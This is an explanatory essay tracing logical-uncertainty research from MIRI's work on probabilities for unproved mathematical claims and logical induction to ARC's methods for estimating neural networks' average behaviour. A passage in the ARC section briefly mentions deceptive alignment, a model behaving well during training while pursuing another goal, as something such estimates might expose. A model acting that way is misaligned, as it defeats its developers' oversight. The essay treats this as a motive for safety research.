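# From logical uncertainty to heuristic arguments about neural networks

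## The question and the two research programmes

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth or falsity follows from mathematics, but which the reasoner has not had the time or means to work out. One example is whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. Two non-profit research organisations in Berkeley, California, have studied problems of this kind because they think the answers matter for the safety of artificial intelligence. Between about 2012 and 2016, researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for a principled way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Since 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for ways to estimate mathematical quantities that would take too much computation to calculate, above all the average behaviour of neural networks, the programs behind current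 AI systems.

### A remote digit of π

Nobody will compute the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π any time soon. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) gives the record as 314 trillion digits, which took a single server nearly 110 days. Position 10¹⁰⁰ is more than 10⁸⁵ times further out. Even so, whether that digit is a 7 is already fixed.

Even so, 10% looks like the right probability. Each of the ten possible digits appears about equally often among those computed so far, and nobody has found a pattern that would help predict one so far out. Anyone who accepted even odds on a 7 at this position and a thousand others as remote should expect to lose heavily.

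This 10% expresses a different kind of uncertainty from the 50% that one gives to a coin toss. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that they did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and they can remove it only by looking at the coin. Or they may know the input as well, but be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and they have not done the calculation. In that case they can remove the uncertainty just by thinking. An early draft of the same work points out that a person who reasoned about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit for long enough could rightly move from 10% to nearly 0% or nearly 100% without observing anything new.

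Ordinary probability theory suits the coin and fails on the digit. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), since B holds in every case in which A does. Write φ for the claim that the digit is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the basic rules of arithmetic and the definition of π, so any statement at all implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2:

(1 + 1 = 2) ⇒ φ, and therefore 1 = P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ).

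So φ has probability 1. If the digit is an 8, the same steps give "not φ" probability 1, so φ has probability 0. Either way, φ cannot have probability 10%, and the same argument applies to every other theorem, however long its shortest proof.

This built-in assumption is called logical omniscience. It means that a reasoner who obeys the rules knows every logical consequence of what they believe. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a box with one chute going in and two coming out. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated chain of contraptions that carries a ball from the top to one of the exits. In standard theory, the reasoner can be uncertain about which machine is in the box, but once they know the machine, they must also be certain where the ball will come out, whereas a real person could study the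 complete blueprint and still not know.

Several people have proposed ways to relax the rule about implications so that it applies only once someone has proved the implication in question. This removes the contradiction but doesn't determine a probability for φ. Until someone finds a proof, a reasoner may give φ 10%, 60%, or any other probability, and the hard part is to explain why 10% is better than 60%.

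Practical choices raise the same difficulty as exotic digits. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of a program that must choose between two standard methods of sorting a list, quicksort and mergesort. Quicksort is typically faster, but it may not be on this particular list. Running both and timing them would settle the matter, but it would defeat the purpose because the list would already be sorted. It is more sensible for the program to act on a probability that quicksort is faster on this list, even though whether it is faster is a fact of pure mathematics.

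### MIRI and agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's website, its first goal was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy says the change of name coincided with a shift to technical research, on an agenda it calls "highly theoretical".

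MIRI called that agenda agent foundations, meaning mathematical research on idealised reasoning and decision-making as groundwork for aligning AI. Soares and Fallenstein defended its abstractness by analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal chess play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the full tree, but engineers could use the description to understand what a practical chess program approximates and why a given shortcut might be expected to work. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence lacked such a description, and that testing a system and relying on intuition for what the tests don't cover would not be enough where mistakes could be catastrophic.

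Logical uncertainty was one of four topics they listed under the design of highly reliable agents, and two of the others relied on it. A real agent is part of the world it has to predict, and its own algorithm is one of the computations that determine what happens there. Predicting the world therefore includes predicting computations that the agent cannot finish in advance. To weigh its options, the agent must also consider what would happen if its algorithm returned each action, but a logically omniscient reasoner would know which action it would return before it began to deliberate.

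The programme's main result was the logical inductor of 2016, a procedure for pricing mathematical sentences as if they were shares in a market. MIRI's leadership lost confidence in its research directions around 2020, and the institute now works mainly on public communication and governance.

### ARC and the behaviour of neural networks

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visiting researcher's account, it had a reputation for being unusually theoretical even among AI safety organisations. But it studies a concrete problem, which is how to predict a trained neural network's behaviour by analysing the numbers inside it.

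A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. The plainest common design is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each unit in a layer, known as a neuron, multiplies every number from the layer before by a weight of its own and adds up the results. A fixed function then bends the sum. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Without this step the layers would collapse into a single round of weighted sums, and the network could compute nothing more interesting than that. An MLP with two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the final output, computes

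M(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁ x)),

where x is the list of inputs and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of weights. If each layer has n neurons, each table holds n² weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, work with networks of up to 256 neurons per layer. Four hidden layers of that width need five tables, or 327,680 weights, which is tiny beside the largest commercial systems.

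The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The programmer picks a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. In stochastic gradient descent, a computer runs the network on a small batch of examples, averages the loss, works out which small change to each weight would lower that average, makes the change, and repeats the process many times with new batches. The result is a long list of numbers that lets the network perform the task, with no explanation of how it does so. Christiano (2026), in *returning to arc*, gives the example of feeding randomly generated mathematics problems to GPT-5.6, a model made by OpenAI. Anyone can measure how often the model solves them by running it, but Christiano knows of no way to predict that rate by analysing how the model works.

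Running a program on random inputs and averaging the results is Monte Carlo sampling. It requires no understanding of the program, and its expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. This is adequate for most purposes, but not for rare events. If a network does something disastrous on one input in 10¹⁸, finding a single case takes roughly 10¹⁸ runs, and a safety test of a million runs will almost certainly find none. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) presents this as a main reason for looking beyond sampling, because a developer who wants to train dangerous behaviour out of a model must first be able to estimate how often it occurs.

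A developer who could calculate a model's behaviour from its weights would not have to wait for the disaster to show up in a sample. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that good estimates of this kind for the most advanced models should expose deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well throughout training while pursuing some other goal. This remains a hope, because the method the paper describes works on wide, untrained networks with random weights.

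### One problem in two forms

Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input and returns a single number. Its output on a random input is uncertain in the everyday sense, like the coin. But the weights determine its average output over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, just as the definition of π determines the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, so uncertainty about the average is logical uncertainty. A computer that ran the network a billion times a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through every input. Getting the average sooner requires a shortcut, or accepting an estimate.

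In easy cases, the average output can be calculated exactly without sampling. Take a neuron with weights 3 and 4 and two independent inputs, each following the standard bell curve (the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1). The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU over such a curve is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Adding up terms like this one gives the exact average output of any MLP with one hidden layer and inputs of this sort. The method fails with a second hidden layer, because the values reaching that layer have been through ReLU and no longer follow a bell curve, and they depend on one another because they all derive from the same inputs. For networks in general, Wu and colleagues describe exact calculation as "typically intractable". They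 compare the estimates they want to a rapidly converging series for an integral that has no neat formula.

Each research problem can be restated as the other. "The average output of this network is greater than 0.49" is a mathematical sentence, so a method that assigns probabilities to all such sentences must assign one to it. Conversely, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, recover the probability of a sentence by estimating a quantity that equals 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one who knows a program without knowing what it outputs, and anyone who holds a neural network's weights is in the same position. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer uses the old example of a digit of π. He explains the probabilities that ARC works with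 as the bets of a clever gambler with limited computing power, who gives a 50% chance that the trillionth digit is even.

The two programmes differ more in their aims than in their problems, and a theory could serve one aim well and be nearly useless for the other. MIRI wanted to know how an idealised agent should reason about mathematics if it had beliefs about every sentence of a formal language and unlimited time to improve them. ARC wants an accurate estimate for one given computation, using limited computing resources. It also wants to derive that estimate from the computation's structure, treating quantities as unrelated until someone notices a connection, rather than generalising from sampled cases.

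This makes it hard to say how the later programme is related to the earlier one. Christiano links the two directly, since Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda cites his proposal for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, seven years before ARC existed. But when Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out ARC's approach, they named a 2012 blog post about prime numbers by the mathematician Terence Tao as its closest forerunner, and they listed the work on logical uncertainty among kinds of reasoning distinct from their own. People who face similar problems can arrive at similar ideas separately, and a researcher who moves to a new problem may stop using most of the old methods. The historical question is which of ARC's ideas came out of the research around MIRI and which its researchers took from elsewhere or worked out for themselves. The answer determines whether agent foundations, a body of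 theory about idealised agents, has contributed ideas to the study of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

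## Probabilities for unproved claims before 2016

Most of the early work measured a reasoner against a standard known as coherence. Let P be a function that gives every sentence of a formal language a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent if it gives 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every disprovable one, and if for any two sentences φ and ψ

P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ),

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The equation splits the cases in which φ holds into those in which ψ holds as well and those in which it doesn't.

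The blog post *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains coherence by building a theory at random. The procedure goes through all the sentences in a fixed order, adding each one with the probability that P gives it conditional on what is already in the theory, and otherwise adding its negation. The result is a complete, consistent theory, and the chance that it contains φ is P(φ). A coherent reasoner's probabilities therefore amount to a distribution over complete theories, each of which already contains all the theorems.

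### Coherence for a reasoner with limited time

A reasoner with limited time can't meet this standard. Take the number M = 2⁶⁷ − 1, which has 21 digits. The French scholar Marin Mersenne believed in the 17th century that M was prime. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented its two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287.

Suppose a reasoner has time for one long multiplication per question. Let φ be "M is prime" and let ψ be "193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = M". When asked about φ, the reasoner doesn't know which of the many possible factors to try, so it gives φ a moderate probability, say 20%. It gives φ∧ψ a probability of 0, because a prime has no such factors. When asked about φ∧¬ψ, it does the multiplication, finds that ψ is true and again answers 0. The left side of the equation is then 0.2 and the right side is 0 + 0.

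The reasoner could fix this by lowering the 20% to 0, but only if it knew which multiplication to do, and there is a sentence like ψ for every pair of numbers. With faster computers, the problem would still arise for larger numbers, since no program can decide in general whether a sentence follows from given axioms.

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed as a remedy that what counts as possible should depend on what a person has worked out so far. A false mathematical claim can then keep some probability until the person has a refutation. The logician Haim Gaifman made the limits more explicit in 2004. According to Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Gaifman defines probabilities only for a finite set of sentences and requires consistency only along deductions that stay inside that set. One of Gaifman's examples was Mersenne's belief about M, which implies that 0 = 1 when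 combined with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication and primes. If the finite set leaves out the sentences needed for that deduction, the belief doesn't violate the consistency requirement.

Both proposals excuse Mersenne, but they would equally excuse someone who gave the same claim 2% or 95%.

### Choosing among coherent beliefs

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Ng and colleagues instead kept coherence in full and asked which coherent P a reasoner should start from. They looked for conditions on P that would let the reasoner learn from evidence, including evidence for general laws.

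One condition is non-dogmatism, which has been traced to the 19th-century thinker Antoine Augustin Cournot. A sentence that could be true must not get probability 0, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0. Another condition, from Gaifman's 1964 work, requires the probability of "every n has the property" to equal the limit of the probabilities that the first instance holds, that the first two hold, and so on. Without this condition, a reasoner could be certain of every instance and still doubt the general claim.

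These two conditions conflict in their strongest forms. For each particular number, the usual axioms of arithmetic prove that it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 from those axioms. Each of these instances therefore has probability 1, and Gaifman's condition gives probability 1 to the general claim that no number encodes such a proof. The negation of the general claim then has probability 0. But Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms, if consistent, cannot refute that negation, so strict non-dogmatism would give it a positive probability. Hutter and colleagues proved that a weaker form of non-dogmatism is compatible with Gaifman's condition, and that a P satisfying both can learn general laws in the limit.

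They also had a rule for choosing P when a reasoner's knowledge doesn't fix the probability of every sentence, as it usually doesn't. They chose the P closest to the starting one that fits what is known, measuring closeness by relative entropy, which is roughly the amount of information needed to get from one distribution to the other. Suppose the starting P treats all four combinations of truth values for A and B as equally likely, and the reasoner then learns only that P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.5. In this simple case, the rule makes A and B independent because that adds the least information, so P(A∧B) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

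All of this work assumes a reasoner with unlimited powers of deduction. Any coherent P already assigns probability 1 to the correct value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, so the problem is to choose probabilities for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Hutter and colleagues only sketched how a real machine might approximate their P.

### Demski's random theories

Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California, wanted a coherent P that a computer could at least approach. The construction in the walkthrough starts with P and uses it to set the probabilities of random theories. Demski reversed this by starting with a way of generating random theories and defining P(φ) as the probability that such a theory contains φ.

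A simple random grammar produces sentences one at a time, short ones more often than long ones. The process runs forever, keeping each new sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. Suppose the axioms rule out A and B both being true, and consider only the sentences A, ¬A, B and ¬B, each equally likely to come up. Let P(A) be the probability that A is eventually kept. A comes first a quarter of the time and is kept. If B or ¬A comes first, A is excluded. If ¬B comes first, A and ¬A are equally likely to be kept. So P(A) = ¼ + ¼ × ½ = ⅜. By symmetry, P(B) is also ⅜, so the chance that neither is true is ¼.

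Demski proved that the resulting P is coherent. The process never keeps a contradiction. It eventually selects every provable sentence and keeps it, because a provable sentence never conflicts with the sentences already kept.

No computer can run this process exactly, because it would have to determine whether each new sentence leads to a contradiction. Demski's approximation limits the time for this check. To estimate P(A), a program draws sentences until A or ¬A appears, spends a time t after each draw looking for a contradiction, and drops the sentence if it finds one. It then records which of the two appeared and starts again with a larger t. The share of runs that end in A converges to P(A), because the program finds every contradiction once t is large enough.

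The approximation is more interesting than the limit for a reasoner who is short of time. In the example, until the program finds the conflict between A and B, it gives each of them probability ½ and gives A∧B probability ¼, as if A and B were independent. Once it finds the conflict, its estimates for A, B and A∧B move towards ⅜, ⅜ and 0. More generally, the program treats a theorem whose proof is too long to find like a sentence with no proof. It bases the probability on how well the sentence fits the evidence, using whatever connections it has time to find.

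Demski did not present this as a complete solution and pointed out, for example, that the probability of a general law doesn't go to 1 as the number of confirmed instances grows without limit. The process may draw "some number is an exception" early on, and no finite list of instances contradicts that statement. The prior of Hutter and colleagues avoids this problem but is much harder to approximate.

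At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Christiano, Jeremy Hahn and others looked for a better-behaved prior. In a note on the workshop, Hahn judged Demski's proposal the closest to satisfactory of those available, but found that both it and Hutter's fail a condition that the participants had trouble even stating precisely. The problem arises when a reasoner knows how often something is true but not in which cases. Suppose the reasoner knows only that a property Q holds for 90% of the numbers below 10¹⁰⁰. The sensible probability for Q(7) is 90%. Demski's process gives a probability near one half, because it is about as likely to draw ¬Q(7) as Q(7), and neither draw contradicts the known fact, which allows 10⁹⁹ exceptions.

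*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of blog posts, describes a later version of the process that draws random programs that print sentences, rather than drawing single sentences, so that one short program can add infinitely many axioms at once. Its inventors might have hoped that this version would predict observations as well as Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that it doesn't, but acknowledges a gap at the end of its proof.

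### Christiano's papers of 2013 and 2014

Christiano's first contribution was about self-reference. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define its own truth. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is false", which is true exactly when it is false. Christiano came to a week-long MIRI workshop with the idea that probabilities might escape the paradox. He co-wrote the resulting 2013 paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

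They added a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences could be about the reasoner's own probabilities. This brings the paradox back in a new form. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 0.4". A reasoner who knew its own probabilities exactly could not consistently assign one to G. If P(G) were below 0.4, the reasoner would know that G is true and would have to give it probability 1. If P(G) were 0.4 or more, the reasoner would know that G is false and would have to give it probability 0.

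The paper solves this by letting the reasoner know its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. Under this rule P(G) must be exactly 0.4. The reasoner is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.39 and 0.41, or in any narrower range around 0.4, but assigns only 40% probability to the claim that P(G) is below 0.4. The paper uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that some coherent P obeys the rule for every sentence at once. The logical inductor of 2016 relies on a similar imprecision to handle sentences about its own prices.

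The proof gives no way to compute P, and because P is coherent, it describes the beliefs of a logically omniscient reasoner. Christiano's next report, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, is about what a reasoner should believe before it has finished thinking. MIRI published it in June 2014, when Christiano was a student at the University of California, Berkeley. The report proposes a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, and for updating them on observations. According to its abstract, the main technical difficulty is to relax logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited resources while preserving its ability to draw useful inferences and learn correctly from evidence.

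Christiano also used the framework to ask how people come to know mathematics. The report treats a mathematical theory as hidden structure that constrains what people observe, and these observations are the evidence that changes the probabilities. If many calculators of different makes all show 143 when someone enters 11 × 13, arithmetic explains the agreement, and the agreement is some evidence for the arithmetic.

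The early draft of *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, groups the report with Hacking's and Demski's work as attempts to relax the rule about implications. These attempts give no guidance on an implication that someone suspects but has not proved. In January 2015 MIRI still held that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists".

### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) sets a concrete task for any method of assigning probabilities quickly. The task uses a sequence of enormous numbers, 3↑ⁿ3, where each additional arrow repeats the operation before it. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3³ = 27. With two arrows the number is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. With three it is 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and probably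 nobody will ever know its first digit.

An algorithm passes the Benford test if the probability it gives to "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" approaches log₁₀(2), or about 30.1%, as n grows. Every number in this sequence is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, by which the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1, this frequency is log₁₀(2) because a number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀(2), and for powers of 3 these fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

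A programmer could pass by simply typing in 0.301. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore generalised the test to every sequence of sentences that looks like a series of tosses of a biased coin. It isn't enough for a share p of the sentences to be true. If every second sentence were true, a reasoner who noticed this should answer 0 and 1 by turns and never 50%. So they define an "irreducible pattern" with probability p as a sequence in which no quick program can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency. For any program W that selects sentences from the sequence within the time limit, let r be the share of true sentences among the first m that it selects. There must be a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up,

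|r − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m,

where k(W) is the length of W in bits. The right-hand side shrinks about as fast as it can without excluding real coin tosses, and longer programs get more leeway because there are so many of them that some will fit by luck. That 3↑ⁿ3 gives such a pattern is a conjecture, but the general test doesn't depend on it.

The algorithm that passes looks for a good reference class, a set of similar questions whose answers are already known. To judge sentence number N, it considers pairs of short programs X and Y that both accept N. X picks out a possible reference class, and Y picks out a part of it that might behave differently. The algorithm goes through the earlier sentences that both programs accept, as far as a proof search can settle them in the time allowed. Call the number of settled sentences Q and the share of true ones F. Each candidate probability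 P then gets the score

B = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ),

where K is the length of a program in bits. A high score is bad: either the reference class is complicated or P fits the record poorly. For each Y the algorithm takes the X with the lowest score, and it then finds the Y for which that score is highest. Its answer is the P that does best against its own worst Y.

Suppose 30% of the sentences in a sequence are true and the candidate P is 50%. With a Y of 10 bits, the second term is about 1.3 after 10,000 settled cases and about 117 after 100 million, and it keeps growing. For the correct P, X can be the program that picks out the sequence itself. By the definition of an irreducible pattern, no Y can then raise the score above some fixed limit C. For a wrong P, Y can be the program that picks out the sequence. Any X longer than C bits then scores above C. There are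 only finitely many other choices of X, and each selects a subsequence in which the frequency settles at the true p, so the misfit eventually exceeds C for all of them. From some point on, every noticeably wrong candidate therefore loses to the correct P.

The conference version of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains how the Benford test differs from earlier proposals. Demski and Christiano had fixed a sentence and let the computing power grow. The probability of every theorem then tends to 1, which only weakly constrains what to believe in the meantime. The Benford test instead fixes the method and its time limits, and is about how the method's probabilities behave along a sequence of sentences.

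But this guarantee also holds only in the limit. The theorem doesn't specify how large N must be for the answers to be good, and the algorithm is far too slow to use, since it tries about N candidate probabilities against N² pairs of programs, with up to N sentences to check for each. The sequence 3↑ⁿ3 shows how little the algorithm may help in practice. The first two members begin with 2 and 7, and the third is too large for anyone to compute its first digit, so a reasoner who counted only within this sequence would have seen no 1s in two tries. A person can arrive at 30.1% immediately by noticing that the numbers are powers of 3 and knowing of no reason why they should be unusual ones. The algorithm might do as well if it used powers of 3 in general as its reference class, but it would still be counting cases, and no part of it corresponds to the argument about logarithms.

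Another gap concerns sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The 2015 version considers the sequence φ, ¬¬φ, ¬¬¬¬φ and so on, where each sentence adds a pair of negations to the previous one. The probabilities along this sequence converge to 1 if φ is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable, but they may never converge if it is neither. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could pass the generalised test and also have its probability for every sentence converge to the value given by a single coherent P.

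In 2016 MIRI described the two halves of that question as separate subproblems: respecting logical relations, such as the rule about implications, and respecting frequencies, so that if 90% of similar claims have been true, the next one gets about 90%. Demski's prior respects logical relations and gives Q(7) about one half. The Benford algorithm respects frequencies, but it can give "A and B" a higher probability than A. Garrabrant and colleagues called this inattention to the probability axioms the main drawback of their approach, and called combining their approach with the earlier ones "an important next step".

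## Logical induction, 2016

Garrabrant and colleagues took that next step in *Logical Induction*, which MIRI released in September 2016. They treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which the reasoner must buy and sell bets. In place of a list of rules for these probabilities, they required that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited money from the reasoner at limited risk. A reasoner that meets this requirement respects both logical relations and frequencies.

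The idea adapts an old defence of probability theory, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone gives heads and tails a probability of ⅓ each. They will sell a bet that pays $1 on either outcome for about 33 cents, so a buyer can take both bets for 67 cents and collect $1 however the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book, and only a reasoner who obeys the rules of probability is safe from all Dutch books. This standard is too strict for mathematical claims, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the reasoner hasn't proved can always win. Hacking in 1967 and the philosopher Ellery Eells in 1990 had called for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened it by counting only the betting strategies that an efficient program can carry out.

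### The criterion

A logical inductor receives theorems day by day from a deductive process. Let Dₙ be the finite set of sentences released by day n; no sentence is ever withdrawn. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem that can be proved in Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) in at most n characters. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement of the result, compares the process to a community of mathematicians and programmers working through conjectures while an onlooker guesses which will turn out to be true.

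Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. The reasoner has to buy or sell any number of shares at the posted price.

A trader is a program that places an order each day. Its running time on day n is at most a fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. The order is a formula that turns the prices so far, including today's, into numbers of shares to buy or sell. These numbers must vary continuously with the prices, or the self-reference paradox from Christiano's 2013 paper would return. If traders could buy "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, no price would balance their orders. A continuous order can't jump from buying to selling, so at some price in between the trader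 does neither. In an early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity condition as letting traders see prices only to finite precision.

It remains to define when a trader is winning, since many of its shares may be in sentences that nobody has settled. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader's net worth in a world W is its cash plus $1 for every share it holds in a sentence that is true in W, minus $1 for every such share it has sold. Write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for this net worth after the trades of the first n days. The trader exploits the market if the set

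{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it. In a short restatement, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe the forbidden strategies as those that earn unbounded profits with finite risk tolerance.

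Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the process releases the sentence on day t, the trader has risked about t × 50 cents by then. From then on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that never get settled. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader gains at least $5 without predicting which is true. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat this every day.

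### Betting on the digits of π

Let φₙ be the sentence "the A(n)th digit of π is a 7", where A grows so fast that no trader can compute the digit by day n. A share in φₙ pays $1 if the sentence is true. Suppose the market keeps pricing each new φₙ at 5 cents. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process settles that digit, then buys a share in the latest φₙ and repeats this. After 1,000 settled bets it has paid $50. The first 1,000 decimal places of π contain 95 sevens. If the remote digits are similar, the trader has collected $95, a profit of $45. In the long run it gains an average of 5 cents per share.

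The trader has to wait for each bet to settle because the definition of exploitation considers the worst plausible world. If it bought a share every day and the process had settled only 100 digits by day 10,000, it would have 9,900 open bets that cost $495. In some plausible world none of those digits is a 7, and the trader loses all of this money. As the backlog grew, the worst-case loss would grow without limit, so the trader would not count as exploiting the market. With one open bet at a time, it never has more than 5 cents at stake on unsettled digits. Because its profit on settled bets also grows in the long run, its net worth never falls below some fixed level.

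To make its orders continuous, the trader buys a full share at 8 cents or less, nothing at 9 cents or more, and a proportionate fraction in between, so half a share at 8.5 cents. A market that raises its price to 8 cents still loses 2 cents a share. At 9 cents it is safe from this trader, but not from another that uses thresholds of 9.8 and 9.9 cents. Other traders sell when the price is slightly too high. There is a trader for every margin of error, so the only prices that no trader can exploit are those that approach 10 cents:

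Pₙ(φₙ) → 0.1 as n → ∞,

where Pₙ is the price on day n. The theorem assumes that the digits are pseudorandom relative to the market, which means that any efficient rule for picking out some of the sentences, even one that uses the market's own prices, finds that a tenth of them are true. The same argument gives the right answer on the Benford test if the first digits in that sequence are equally unpredictable.

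### How the algorithm finds prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by showing how to construct one. The first step is to list all efficient traders. No program can reliably tell which programs run in polynomial time, so the construction pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program if it exceeds the time limit set by the polynomial. The kth trader on the list starts trading on day k.

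The second step limits losses. The algorithm makes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could leave the copy owing more than its budget in some plausible world. It then adds the orders together, giving weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ to the copy of trader k with budget b. With these weights, the copies together can never lose more than $2.

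The last step is to find prices at which this combined trader can't gain. Suppose there is one sentence with price p, and two traders. The first has weight ½ and buys 0.8 − p shares. The second has weight ¼ and buys 0.2 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. Their combined order is

½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.2 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p,

which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price the first trader's weighted order is to buy 0.1 shares and the second's is to sell 0.1, so whether the sentence is true or false, one gains exactly what the other loses.

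With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others. The algorithm's existence proof therefore uses an adjustment rule that changes all the prices at once:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered)).

The rule raises the price of whatever the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot make a profit. Some of these prices may be irrational, so the program searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader's best possible gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Over all days, the combined trader gains less than $1.

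This is enough to prove the theorem. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies would gain without limit. The other copies lose at most $2, so the combined trader would also gain without limit. But the combined trader gains less than $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

The 10% probability for digits of π results from trading and is not built into the algorithm. The list also contains traders that keep buying bets on a 7 at any price below 20 cents, which pushes the price up. While the price is too high, these traders lose money to the sellers, and once their budgets are gone they no longer affect it.

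The same accounting shows how slow this can be. A copy of trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. Suppose the trader in sevens is 20th on the list, which is generous because the list includes every program, and needs a budget of $10 to survive runs of bad luck. Its gains are then limited to 3 × 2³⁰ dollars, or about $3.2 billion. At 5 cents a share, it could win about 64 billion settled bets before the proof ruled out a price of 5 cents. Other traders may correct the price much sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

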